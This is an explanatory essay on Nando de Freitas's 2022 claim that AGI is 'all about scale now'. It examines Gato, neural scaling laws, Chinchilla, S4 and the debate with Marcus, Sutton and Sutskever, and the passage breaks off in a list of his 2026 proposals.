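# Nando de Freitas's "The Game is Over" claim and the scaling hypothesis

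## What did Nando de Freitas say in May 2022, and what prompted it?

On 14 May 2022 Nando de Freitas, a research director at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that the quest for artificial general intelligence was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable and adaptable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Nobody had built one yet, and researchers disagreed about whether existing methods could ever produce one.

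Those methods centred on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training makes small changes to the parameters until the network's predictions fit its data. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used. The scaling hypothesis is the view that scaling known kinds of neural network will produce general intelligence.

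De Freitas made the claim as an AI insider. He had trained neural networks since the 1990s, held professorships at the University of British Columbia and at Oxford, and joined DeepMind in 2014, when Google bought an Oxford spin-off called Dark Blue Labs. In September 2024 he moved to Microsoft AI as a vice president. Microsoft AI's profile *Nando de Freitas* (2025) lists him on its multimodal team, which works on understanding images and generating films and games.

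The scaling hypothesis predates de Freitas's posts. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen set it out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to OpenAI's newly announced language model, GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Branwen took this as support for an old and unpopular idea, that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at enormous scale.

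Branwen distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, once researchers have a design that scales well and suits many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour then emerges because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything in its training data, so AGI would require mainly money and hardware. In the weak form, people must still find the right algorithms, more or less rebuilding the brain module by module. Compute still matters, because the modules will be huge and a bigger computer is a better tool for finding them, but each module is a separate invention, so AGI would also require an unknown number of new ideas.

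### Gato

Gato, a system that DeepMind had unveiled that week, prompted the posts. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a single neural network that plays Atari games, captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. De Freitas was one of three senior authors among the paper's twenty, and its list of contributions credits him with overseeing the project "from its inception".

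Gato is a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-3. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, the units that text, images or actions are cut into, and predicts the next one from those before it. Gato turns all its data into such sequences. Text becomes word fragments, each with a number below 32,000. A button press becomes an integer from 0 to 1,023. Joint torques, the turning forces in a robot's joints, vary continuously, so the program squeezes each reading into the range from −1 to 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 upwards. An image becomes a row of patches, each 16 pixels by 16. In this form, the network can process a conversation and a robot's movements in the same way.

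Training then minimises a loss, a measure of prediction error. For one sequence it is

L(θ) = −Σₗ m(l) log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁; θ)

where sₗ is the token at position l and θ stands for the parameters. The mask m(l) equals 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 otherwise, so Gato learns to predict words and actions but never has to predict what it will see next.

Gato learned by imitation, using supervised learning. Specialist agents had already learned tasks such as Atari games by trial and error, each covering one task or family of tasks. The DeepMind team recorded these agents, kept the episodes that scored at least 80% of what the specialist could sustain, and trained Gato to predict their moves. The paper counts 604 tasks, and its inventory lists 596 control tasks and eight collections of text or of images with text. Control data made up about 85% of the training mix and plain text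 under 7%, which helps explain why Gato was so much worse at conversation than at games.

With about 1.2 billion parameters, Gato was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The team kept it small because the robot arm needed a new command twenty times a second, and a bigger network could not have run fast enough on the hardware of the day. Reed and colleagues expected faster chips and better designs to make larger models practical, and they closed by predicting that "scaling up and iterating on this same basic approach" would yield a useful general-purpose agent. The paper supports this prediction with a small scaling curve based on three model sizes.

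Gato's achievement was performing many different tasks with one set of parameters, though with some loss of skill. The team scored each control task from 0% for random play to 100% for the specialist's level. Gato passed 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters. That is a lenient threshold, and Gato had usually trained on the task being tested. It also had a successful demonstration in its prompt. On Atari, it reached the human average or better in 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44.

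The paper made Gato's limits plain. Gato could attend to only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single image could use more than a hundred, so in some environments it saw just a few moments of the past. Its chat was "often superficial or factually incorrect". Early attempts to teach it a new environment through the prompt alone did not significantly improve its performance, and its first prominent critic focused on this weakness.

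### Greene's column

On 13 May, Tristan Greene, who covered AI for the technology site The Next Web, published *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022). He called Gato perhaps the most impressive all-in-one machine-learning kit yet, but it saddened him because he saw two of the world's best-funded laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, pursuing the same dead-end approach. He defined AGI as an AI able to do and learn anything a human could, given the same access. He argued that neither laboratory had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, building a machine that learns new things without training.

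In his best-known line, he compared Gato to "a video game console that can store 600 different games" rather than a single game with 600 ways to play it. He called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". Despite the headline, he declined to say "never" in the text and predicted instead that AGI would not arrive "in our lifetimes".

The console comparison is wrong about how Gato is built. Gato is one network that uses the same parameters for every task, and Reed and colleagues distinguish this from the common practice of reusing a design and training it afresh for each task. The comparison describes Gato's behaviour better, though the evidence is mixed. The team tested whether Gato's training helped it learn something new by asking the robot to put a blue block on a green one, when every robot demonstration in its original training had shown red on blue. After further training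 that included 500 human demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 tries. This result counts against the comparison, because having old games in memory doesn't make a console better at a new one. But when the team held back the Atari game Boxing and then taught it to a smaller version of Gato, the earlier training didn't help, and a network with random starting parameters seemed to do better.

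### The thread

De Freitas replied the next day in a thread, which The Next Web printed in a follow-up by Greene. He began by dismissing "Someone's opinion article" and gave his own opinion: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed the remaining work in technical terms, each of which corresponds to something in the Gato paper.

| In the post | What it asks for | Where Gato stood |
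|---|---|---|
| "bigger" | more parameters | about 1.2 billion |
| "safer" | less risk of harm, above all from models that act | tools for limiting harm still underdeveloped, by the team's own account |
| "compute efficient" | more ability from each arithmetic operation | about four days of training on a 16-by-16 block of Google's AI chips |
| "faster at sampling" | less delay when the model produces its output | fast enough for a robot arm only because the model was small |
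| "smarter memory" | better use of a longer past | 1,024 tokens |
| "more modalities" | more kinds of input and output, such as sound | text, images, sensor readings and actions |
| "INNOVATIVE DATA" | new sources of training material | mostly recordings of specialist agents, with no web-sized collection of control data to draw on |
| "on/offline" | learning from live experience as well as from fixed recordings | recordings only |

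The list ends with an ellipsis, so he did not mean it to be complete. It reads like a set of tasks for Gato's successor, although he never names Gato in the thread and refers only to "these models".

In the second post he made his claim about AGI: "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI." He added that research on these problems was needed, giving "S4 for greater memory" as an example. S4 is a design for handling long sequences. In a standard transformer every token attends to every other, so doubling the sequence length roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. S4's computation grows far more slowly with length.

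De Freitas added that the field did not need "Philosophy about symbols", a jab at a long-running dispute. Some researchers hold that intelligence requires symbol manipulation, meaning computation with explicit symbols and rules, as in algebra or ordinary software, and that engineers will have to build this in. De Freitas regarded symbols as tools in the world, like any others, and wrote that "big nets have no issue creating them and manipulating them". The psychologist Gary Marcus, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, answered him within days.

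De Freitas also gives credit to others in the rest of the thread. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder of OpenAI, "is right", he wrote, adding a cat emoji, presumably because "gato" is Spanish and Portuguese for cat. He did not say what Sutskever was right about. Al-Sibai's story for Futurism, *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, linked the remark to Sutskever's suggestion a few months earlier that some neural networks may already be "slightly conscious". The more natural reading is that de Freitas meant Sutskever's confidence in what large networks can do, for which Sutskever was equally well known, because the thread is about that and never discusses consciousness.

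De Freitas said that the computer scientist Rich Sutton was right too. Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods that exploit computing power keep beating hand-crafted ones. De Freitas called the lesson "rather sweet" and said he had learned it a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

De Freitas did not say in the thread when AGI would arrive. Greene was unconvinced, and wrote in the follow-up that he feared AGI was decades away, "centuries, perhaps". A few weeks later, in *The Long, Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, Greene (2022) gave the early-to-mid 2100s as his best guess and argued that AGI would require an entirely new conceptual approach to machine learning.

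### What the press made of it

Greene thought "it's all about scale now" was "a pretty hard-to-misinterpret statement". The coverage over the next nine days suggests otherwise.

In *'The Game is Over'*, Cuthbertson (2022) reported in the Independent that, according to de Freitas, Gato "needs to just be scaled up" to rival human intelligence. The word "just" and the idea of enlarging Gato in particular were the newspaper's. Cuthbertson also combined the first two posts into one quotation, adding "all" to "It's about making these models bigger", cutting "scaling" from "Solving these scaling challenges", and omitting the sentence about needing further research, which mentioned S4. De Freitas had used "scaling challenges" to refer to the whole list, including memory, data and safety. Without the phrase, readers could not tell that by scale he meant more than size.

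Other outlets reported the claim similarly. The Express Tribune's *Google's DeepMind on the verge of achieving human AI* (2022) repeated that Gato had to be scaled up and that de Freitas thought AGI inevitable. TweakTown's *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI* reported him as claiming that AGI "is all but here". O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks*, a sceptical essay on the episode, described his claim as being that the hard work was over and the rest was "a simple matter of scaling". *The Robo-pocalypse Is Upon Us*, in the trade magazine B&T, cut off his list after "more modalities" in its main text, but embedded the original post and said that he admitted much work remained.

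Several headlines also presented de Freitas's view as an announcement by DeepMind. He had labelled his post "My opinion", and DeepMind had called Gato a generalist agent without claiming that it was close to AGI.

Cuthbertson's story also reported de Freitas's replies on Twitter, which fit poorly with what came before them. When Alex Dimakis, a machine-learning researcher, asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a person talks with a machine and cannot tell it from a human, de Freitas answered, "Far still." To others who asked about the dangers of AGI, he replied that safety was "of paramount importance" and "probably the biggest challenge we face", and that a lack of diversity also worried him a lot.

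## What evidence for scaling could he point to?

In the thread, de Freitas cited people, not data. The Gato paper, by Reed and colleagues, gives a better idea of the evidence he had. Two of their reasons for using one large model for everything concern scale. They write that such models keep improving as data, compute and size grow, citing two studies of language models. They also write that general methods that make good use of compute have tended to overtake specialised ones, citing Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In addition, they ran a small scaling experiment.

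### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward by trial and error. His essay concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Such knowledge helps at first, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it perform better.

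Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and neural networks later won with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

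Sutton's argument rests on historical cases that he selected. They are also narrow tasks on which success is fairly easy to judge. The cases are good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge, which is how de Freitas used the essay when he dismissed "Philosophy about symbols". They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, which nobody has yet achieved through either hand-built knowledge or scaling.

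The essay also doesn't support every claim that people have since based on it. Sutton wrote it more than a year before GPT-3 and never mentions transformers or language models. He doesn't claim that any one design is sufficient, or that the field has nothing left to invent. Researchers had to invent self-play, convolution and the statistical speech models before anyone could scale them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation."

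### The first scaling laws

The numbers came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted the next token of text. The loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the size of the model by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same, smaller factor. For parameters the formula is

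L(N) = (N꜀/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a fitted constant. Data and compute have formulas of the same shape. Each one holds only when the other ingredients aren't in short supply.

| What grows | Exponent | Fall in loss from one doubling | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | about 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | about 6% | about 1,500 times |
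| Compute, spent optimally | 0.050 | about 3% | about a million times |

These are steeply diminishing returns, but people were impressed by how regular they were. The compute trend held across eight orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models, extend the trend line and estimate what a much more expensive model would achieve. The transformer's shape hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If size matters so much more than shape, someone might understandably conclude that the remaining work is mostly about scale.

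The line cannot go on forever, because text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss down to zero. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their formulas would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though they warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. Laboratories followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was much larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

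In March 2022, weeks before the thread, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this advice was wrong. The team trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a network's adjustments shrink during training. The OpenAI team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

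They fitted the loss with a formula in three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and E is the minimum loss, which remains because text is unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To test the finding, the team trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Putting both models into the formula gives:

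| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little data. With these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done slightly worse than Chinchilla.

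That last result is fragile. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a higher floor, 1.82, and quite different constants for data (B = 2,085 and β = 0.37). The original team had rounded its constants too much, and a mistake in its set-up had stopped the fitting program early. The new constants give a predicted loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's advantage is about half as large, and the infinitely large model would now beat it. The new fit still supports the original practical advice, because it puts the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

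Chinchilla gave de Freitas qualified support. More compute still lowered loss, but making models "bigger" was not enough, because the training data had to grow too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute. They acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare, and that the trend bent slightly at the highest compute budgets, so the best models might be even smaller than they had estimated.

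### Gato's three points

Both laws describe language models. For an agent like Gato, de Freitas had only the comparison in the Gato paper. Reed and colleagues trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters and tracked their average score on the control tasks, as a percentage of the specialists' scores. After the same number of training tokens, each larger model scored higher than the smaller ones.

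Three points can't support much extrapolation. The largest model was 15 times the size of the smallest, while the OpenAI study covered a range of about a million-fold. The DeepMind team fitted no formula, and fitting one would not have helped much. A curve with a floor, a constant and an exponent has three unknowns, so it can usually be made to pass through three points, leaving no data to check it. Matching GPT-3's size would require making Gato another 150 times larger. The measure is also awkward because it is a score against a specialist, not a loss, and there is no particular reason to expect imitation to keep improving at the same rate as it nears the specialist's level.

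The curve also covers only tasks that Gato had trained on. To save compute, the team used only the 364-million-parameter version when it held back four tasks to test how well Gato could learn something new. So the paper can't show whether a bigger Gato would have learned unfamiliar games better, which was close to Greene's complaint. The nearest evidence comes from simulated block stacking with shapes left out of the original training, where the larger versions generally needed fewer demonstrations to adapt.

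Some evidence suggested that Gato was too small for its data. It processed about 520 billion tokens in training, or roughly 440 per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. But the ratio of 20 comes from text used about once in training, whereas Gato's training made about 40 passes through its main set of Atari recordings. Reed and colleagues nonetheless concluded that performance "across all tasks including dialogue" would rise with scale. Their scaling curve didn't include dialogue, so they were relying on the language-model studies for that part of the claim.

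### From lower loss to AGI

Even if the scaling laws hold, they predict only the average error in guessing the next token, whereas AGI is a claim about what a system can do. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They also suggested that a smooth curve might conceal sudden changes in ability, much as you can't tell from smooth economic growth which technologies are behind it.

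Chinchilla is a useful test and, on the whole, encouraging for de Freitas, because a small fall in loss came with a substantial gain in measured ability. Its loss, calculated from the formula, is less than 3% below Gopher's, but its average score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, was 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

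The gain was uneven, though. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large and varied collection, but it scored lower in four of the exam subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It also did worse on four of the 62 tasks in a second collection, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. The formula gave no reason to expect these exceptions. Some may be noise, since individual subjects can have few questions, but the number that involve mathematics or logic suggests a pattern.

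Reliability is even harder to infer from a loss curve. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each a single token, and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gives the right token a 99% chance each time will complete the task about 37% of the time, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance will complete it about 90% of the time. Their losses differ by less than 0.01, much less than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Either side of the argument can use this, because the same tiny drop in average loss might turn a useless agent into a dependable one or might only improve predictions of the style of newspaper articles.

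Even a model that reached the floor would only be as good as possible at predicting text. Whether that amounts to general intelligence depends on how much intelligence it takes to predict text well. According to the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, it takes nearly everything that intelligence involves. That may be right, but it is a view about minds and text that isn't part of the scaling laws or tested by them.

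### Where Sutton and Sutskever stand now

De Freitas wrote that Sutton and Sutskever were right. Neither of them now thinks that scaling up today's models will be enough.

Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that large language models are "about mimicking people". Patel's *Richard Sutton* records his argument that the models learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal outside the text, so they can't find out in ordinary use whether they got something right, and they don't learn from what happens next. Patel objected that developers could add goals by further training, and pointed out that models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that in mathematics a system only has to work out the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn how the physical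 world behaves.

Sutton was less sure whether language models are an example of his own lesson. They use enormous amounts of compute, but they are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. This is largely consistent with his 2019 essay, in which he called for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". De Freitas could fairly cite the essay in favour of general methods, but it did not endorse training on human text.

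Sutton was more positive in the 2026 podcast, calling language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough", though one that covers "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", a share that is hard to measure. By then he had co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning after they go into use. The main obstacle is that a network which updates itself on each new example tends to overwrite what it has already learned. Sequoia Capital reports that they plan to give every parameter its own learned rate of change, so that most barely move, and to keep adding new, randomly set units to the network. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton thinks current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* gives the company's long-term goal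 as a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. For now this is a research programme, and it is better evidence of what Sutton believes is missing than of whether he is right.

Sutskever has moved further. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, give or take a few years (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). On his account, de Freitas was writing in the middle of the age of scaling. Sutskever now wants models that learn as efficiently as people do, and he doesn't expect to get them just by adding compute. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

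## Did he mean scale alone, or scale plus new engineering?

De Freitas could have meant that researchers in 2022 already had the designs they needed for AGI and only had to make them bigger, with more data and more compute. Or he could have meant that scaling was the route to AGI but would still require new technical research into areas such as memory, data and speed, though not a new theory of how minds work. A single indispensable invention after May 2022 would be enough to refute the first claim, but someone who believed the second expected inventions.

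You would expect someone who meant scale alone to write about parameters, chips and money and treat the rest as a matter of waiting, and someone who meant scale plus new engineering to describe unsolved problems and call for people to work on them.

The slogans "It's all about scale now!" and "The Game is Over!" fit the scale-alone reading better. But he was replying to a newspaper-style column, and slogans are a poor guide to anyone's considered view. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, his essay responding to the thread, Marcus suspected that de Freitas was being deliberately provocative.

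The thread's dismissal of "Philosophy about symbols" and its appeal to Rich Sutton don't help much either way, though both look like evidence for scale alone. Someone who held either view could have written them. Sutton's general methods still have to be invented, so the appeal to him is compatible with new engineering.

The list of remaining problems is much better evidence, and it favours scale plus engineering. "Bigger" is only one of its eight items. The only item in capitals is "INNOVATIVE DATA", and someone who thought more of the same data would be enough had no reason to write "innovative". De Freitas then wrote that research on these problems, such as S4, "is needed", and in the next sentence that philosophy about symbols isn't, so he was contrasting two kinds of research. My best guess is that the "game" was the contest between approaches to AI, which he thought his side had won.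 That would make the slogans consistent with the list, whereas on the scale-alone reading he contradicted himself within two posts.

### S4

S4, the one piece of research he named, is a good test of whether he meant scale alone, because we can check whether it is just a bigger version of earlier models. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021) introduced S4 about six months before the thread.

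Where a transformer goes back over all the earlier tokens, S4 keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, called the state, and updates it at every step:

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ

yₖ = C xₖ

Here uₖ is the input at step k, xₖ is the state, yₖ is the output, and A, B and C are grids of numbers that the network learns. An input from j steps ago affects the present output through C Aʲ B, which in a long sequence can mean multiplying A by itself thousands of times. Simple versions of this design therefore either lose old inputs or amplify them uncontrollably. If the state is a single number and A is 0.9, about 0.003% of an input is left after 100 steps, while if A is 1.1, the input has grown nearly 14,000-fold.

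The remedy came from earlier mathematical work called HiPPO, which derives values of A that make the state a running summary of the input so far. The state holds weights for a set of standard curves, and the weighted curves add up to an approximation of that input. In one earlier model, replacing a random A with the HiPPO version raised accuracy from 60% to 98% at recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time.

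That earlier model needed far too much computation and memory for general use. Gu and colleagues found a way to rewrite A that made the calculation up to 30 times faster and used about 400 times less memory. During training, when the whole sequence is available, S4 can compute all the outputs in parallel. When generating, it updates its state one step at a time, and each step takes the same amount of computation however long the preceding sequence is.

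*Hieros* (2023), a later paper on agents, gives the cost of processing a sequence of n tokens as proportional to n² for attention and to n log n for S4. Starting from Gato's window of 1,024 tokens, those formulas imply:

| Sequence length | Cost of attention | Cost of S4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 16 | about 5 |
| 16,384 | 256 | about 22 |
| 65,536 | 4,096 | about 102 |

Each column is relative to its own starting point, so the table shows growth, not which method is more efficient at a given length. In direct measurements at 4,096 tokens, S4 trained about five times as fast as a standard transformer and used 9% of the memory.

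S4 was also the first model to do better than chance on Path-X, a test in which a model reads a picture as a string of 16,384 pixels and must decide whether a path connects two markers. The paper reports 88% accuracy for S4 in its introduction and 96% in its main results.

These results came from a new architecture rather than a larger transformer. In their language test, the Stanford team replaced the attention layers of a 247-million-parameter transformer with S4, which brought it to 249 million parameters. The new model generated text 60 times as fast but didn't yet predict it quite as well. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from, was 20.95, compared with 20.51 for the transformer.

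De Freitas liked S4, probably because it could help with longer memory, faster sampling and better use of compute, all of which were on his list. A faster design could have let Gato grow and still run fast enough to control its robot arm. In that sense S4 was research to support scaling, which seems to be what he meant by "scaling challenges".

Researchers later took S4 in the direction he wanted. *Hieros* and *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models* (2024) both use S4-type layers in world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond so that an agent can learn from imagined experience. This took further invention. An agent's training data can run past the end of one episode into the start of the next, so researchers devised a variant that can reset its state partway through a sequence.

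### How Marcus read the thread

Marcus named de Freitas's view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but immediately conceded that this was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that nobody could just make the models bigger and hope for success. He also quoted de Freitas's list in full, and complained that nothing on it, except perhaps "smarter memory", drew on cognitive psychology, linguistics or philosophy. So in May 2022 Marcus understood that de Freitas wanted technical research, but thought it was the wrong kind.

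Further down the same essay, Marcus dropped the distinction and called the rest of the thread "a pure statement of scaling-über-alles". In an October 2022 post about the exchange, he defined the view as the hypothesis that AGI might arise from larger scale "without fundamental new innovation". By his account, de Freitas thought AI needed only "more data, more efficiencies, bigger servers". This summary mentions efficiencies but omits memory, safety and new modalities, as well as Marcus's earlier admission that the label was unfair. Marcus added that de Freitas had never replied to his criticisms.

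Marcus also cited Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, who had seen "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would produce human-level generalisation. This is a good objection to the claim as newspapers reported it, but a weaker one to de Freitas's own position, because he could have agreed with Shanahan and pointed to his list.

Still, I wouldn't call Marcus's October definition a misquotation. De Freitas didn't name any missing principle of intelligence, and he clearly thought the field had the right general approach. Whether he was asking for "fundamental new innovation" depends on whether something like S4 counts as that.

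### Engineering or science?

Machine-learning researchers debated nearly the same question later in 2022 at ICML, one of their main conferences. The motion was that progress towards AI "will be mostly driven by engineering not science". Kyunghyun Cho, who researches neural networks and language, opened for the opposition. The organisers had assigned him that side, so his speech shows how it can be argued but may not reflect what he believed.

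Cho (2022), in *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, granted that superb engineering lay behind the recent large models. He then argued that engineers had been scaling up other people's science:

- Next-word prediction, the training task behind GPT-3, goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. IBM researchers revived it for machine translation in the late 1980s, and neural-network researchers did so several times after that.
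- The rectified linear unit, a simple function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, became standard after two papers around 2010. Neuroscientists had studied similar functions for decades.
- Shortcut connections let a signal skip over layers of a network. They came out of mathematical work in the early 1990s on why the training signal fades as it passes back through many layers.

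Cho allowed that engineers might have made the older alternatives to the rectified linear unit work by tuning them exhaustively, but he doubted that anyone would have kept funding the attempt. He expected the field to face another choice of direction soon, one that only science could guide.

His argument is historical, like Sutton's, and has the same weakness. Past progress needed new science, but that doesn't prove future progress will. Still, his examples make it hard to classify S4 as engineering. Shortcut connections address a signal that fades across layers, and S4 addresses much the same problem across time steps. When Gu and colleagues kept the structure that makes S4 fast but filled it with random values, it performed poorly. The HiPPO values were responsible for S4's success, and they came from a mathematical theory of memory.

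So by Cho's standard de Freitas was calling for science, but by Marcus's he was calling for more of the same, because S4 is still a neural network that learns from data and includes no account of how people think. I think the second reading, scale plus new engineering, still holds in substance, although "engineering" is a slightly misleading word for what de Freitas wanted. He expected new designs and new training methods, and he denied that the field needed a theory of mind or built-in symbols.

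This makes his claim more defensible but harder to test. The list was open-ended, so a supporter can count almost any later advance as another scaling challenge solved. It is fair to judge the claim by what he ruled out. He was wrong if AGI turns out to need symbolic machinery that engineers build in by hand, or if researchers solve everything on the list and the resulting systems still can't do what people do.

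### The 2021 paper on delusions

De Freitas had already co-written a paper that is hard to reconcile with the view that scale alone is enough. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind report published that October, examines what goes wrong when a model that has learned to predict an expert's behaviour starts to act for itself. Its nineteen authors also included Scott Reed, who went on to lead the Gato paper.

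Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert, who knows where the prize is, always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that whichever box gets opened contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

Now let the model choose, without telling it where the prize is. It picks a box at random, since the expert opened each one half the time. It then treats its own choice as it would the expert's, as evidence about where the prize is, and predicts a prize with certainty. The right probability is one half. In symbols, the model uses

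P(prize | a) = 1

where it should use

P(prize | do(a)) = ½

Here a is the choice of box. The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks the choice as the model's own action, which carries no information about what was already in the box. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating that choice as evidence a self-delusion. They open with an imagined fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and goes back to cheeseburgers the next time someone asks.

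The error can compound. The team simulated five slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and four that paid out 25%. An imitator that took its own past choices as evidence tended to repeat them. In one run of twenty turns, it played the same bad machine nineteen times. It settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs. Three runs of each are too few to show how common the problem is.

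The team argued that when the expert knows something the imitator can't see, the bias remains however expressive the model is and however much data it has, even if the data contains every possible sequence of events. They proposed a different kind of training, called counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts, the expert shows what they would have done in the same situation, and the model is corrected towards the expert's choice. This requires an expert to be available during training. The team called doing the same from recordings alone "an open problem", and Gato had only recordings to learn from.

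Seven months before the thread, de Freitas had co-authored a paper claiming that increasing size doesn't fix one important kind of failure. I infer that two items on his list, "INNOVATIVE DATA" and "on/offline", would cover what the paper proposed, though he didn't mention it in the thread. The paper also weakens Marcus's portrayal of the field as uninterested in outside ideas. Marcus's essay lists Pearl among the thinkers whose problems AI had neglected.

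The paper is limited evidence of de Freitas's own view, because it has nineteen authors and nobody can tell from it how strongly he felt about any one sentence. The team also wrote that self-delusion would hardly matter in many domains, because what the model observes already reveals the task. For example, an Atari screen shows which game is on. He could consistently have believed that self-delusion was a real problem and that Gato's approach would go a long way before running into it.

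### What he came to think later

In June 2026 de Freitas wrote that AI was at a "local minimum" in how it trains models, though not in their architectures. The phrase comes from optimisation, where it means a point from which every small step makes things worse even though a better point exists further off. Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum* summarises the proposal in a sentence. He wanted to replace four things:

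- pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of existing data
- post-training, which shapes its behaviour afterwards
- reinforcement learning
- tool scaffolding, the software that lets a model search the web or run programs

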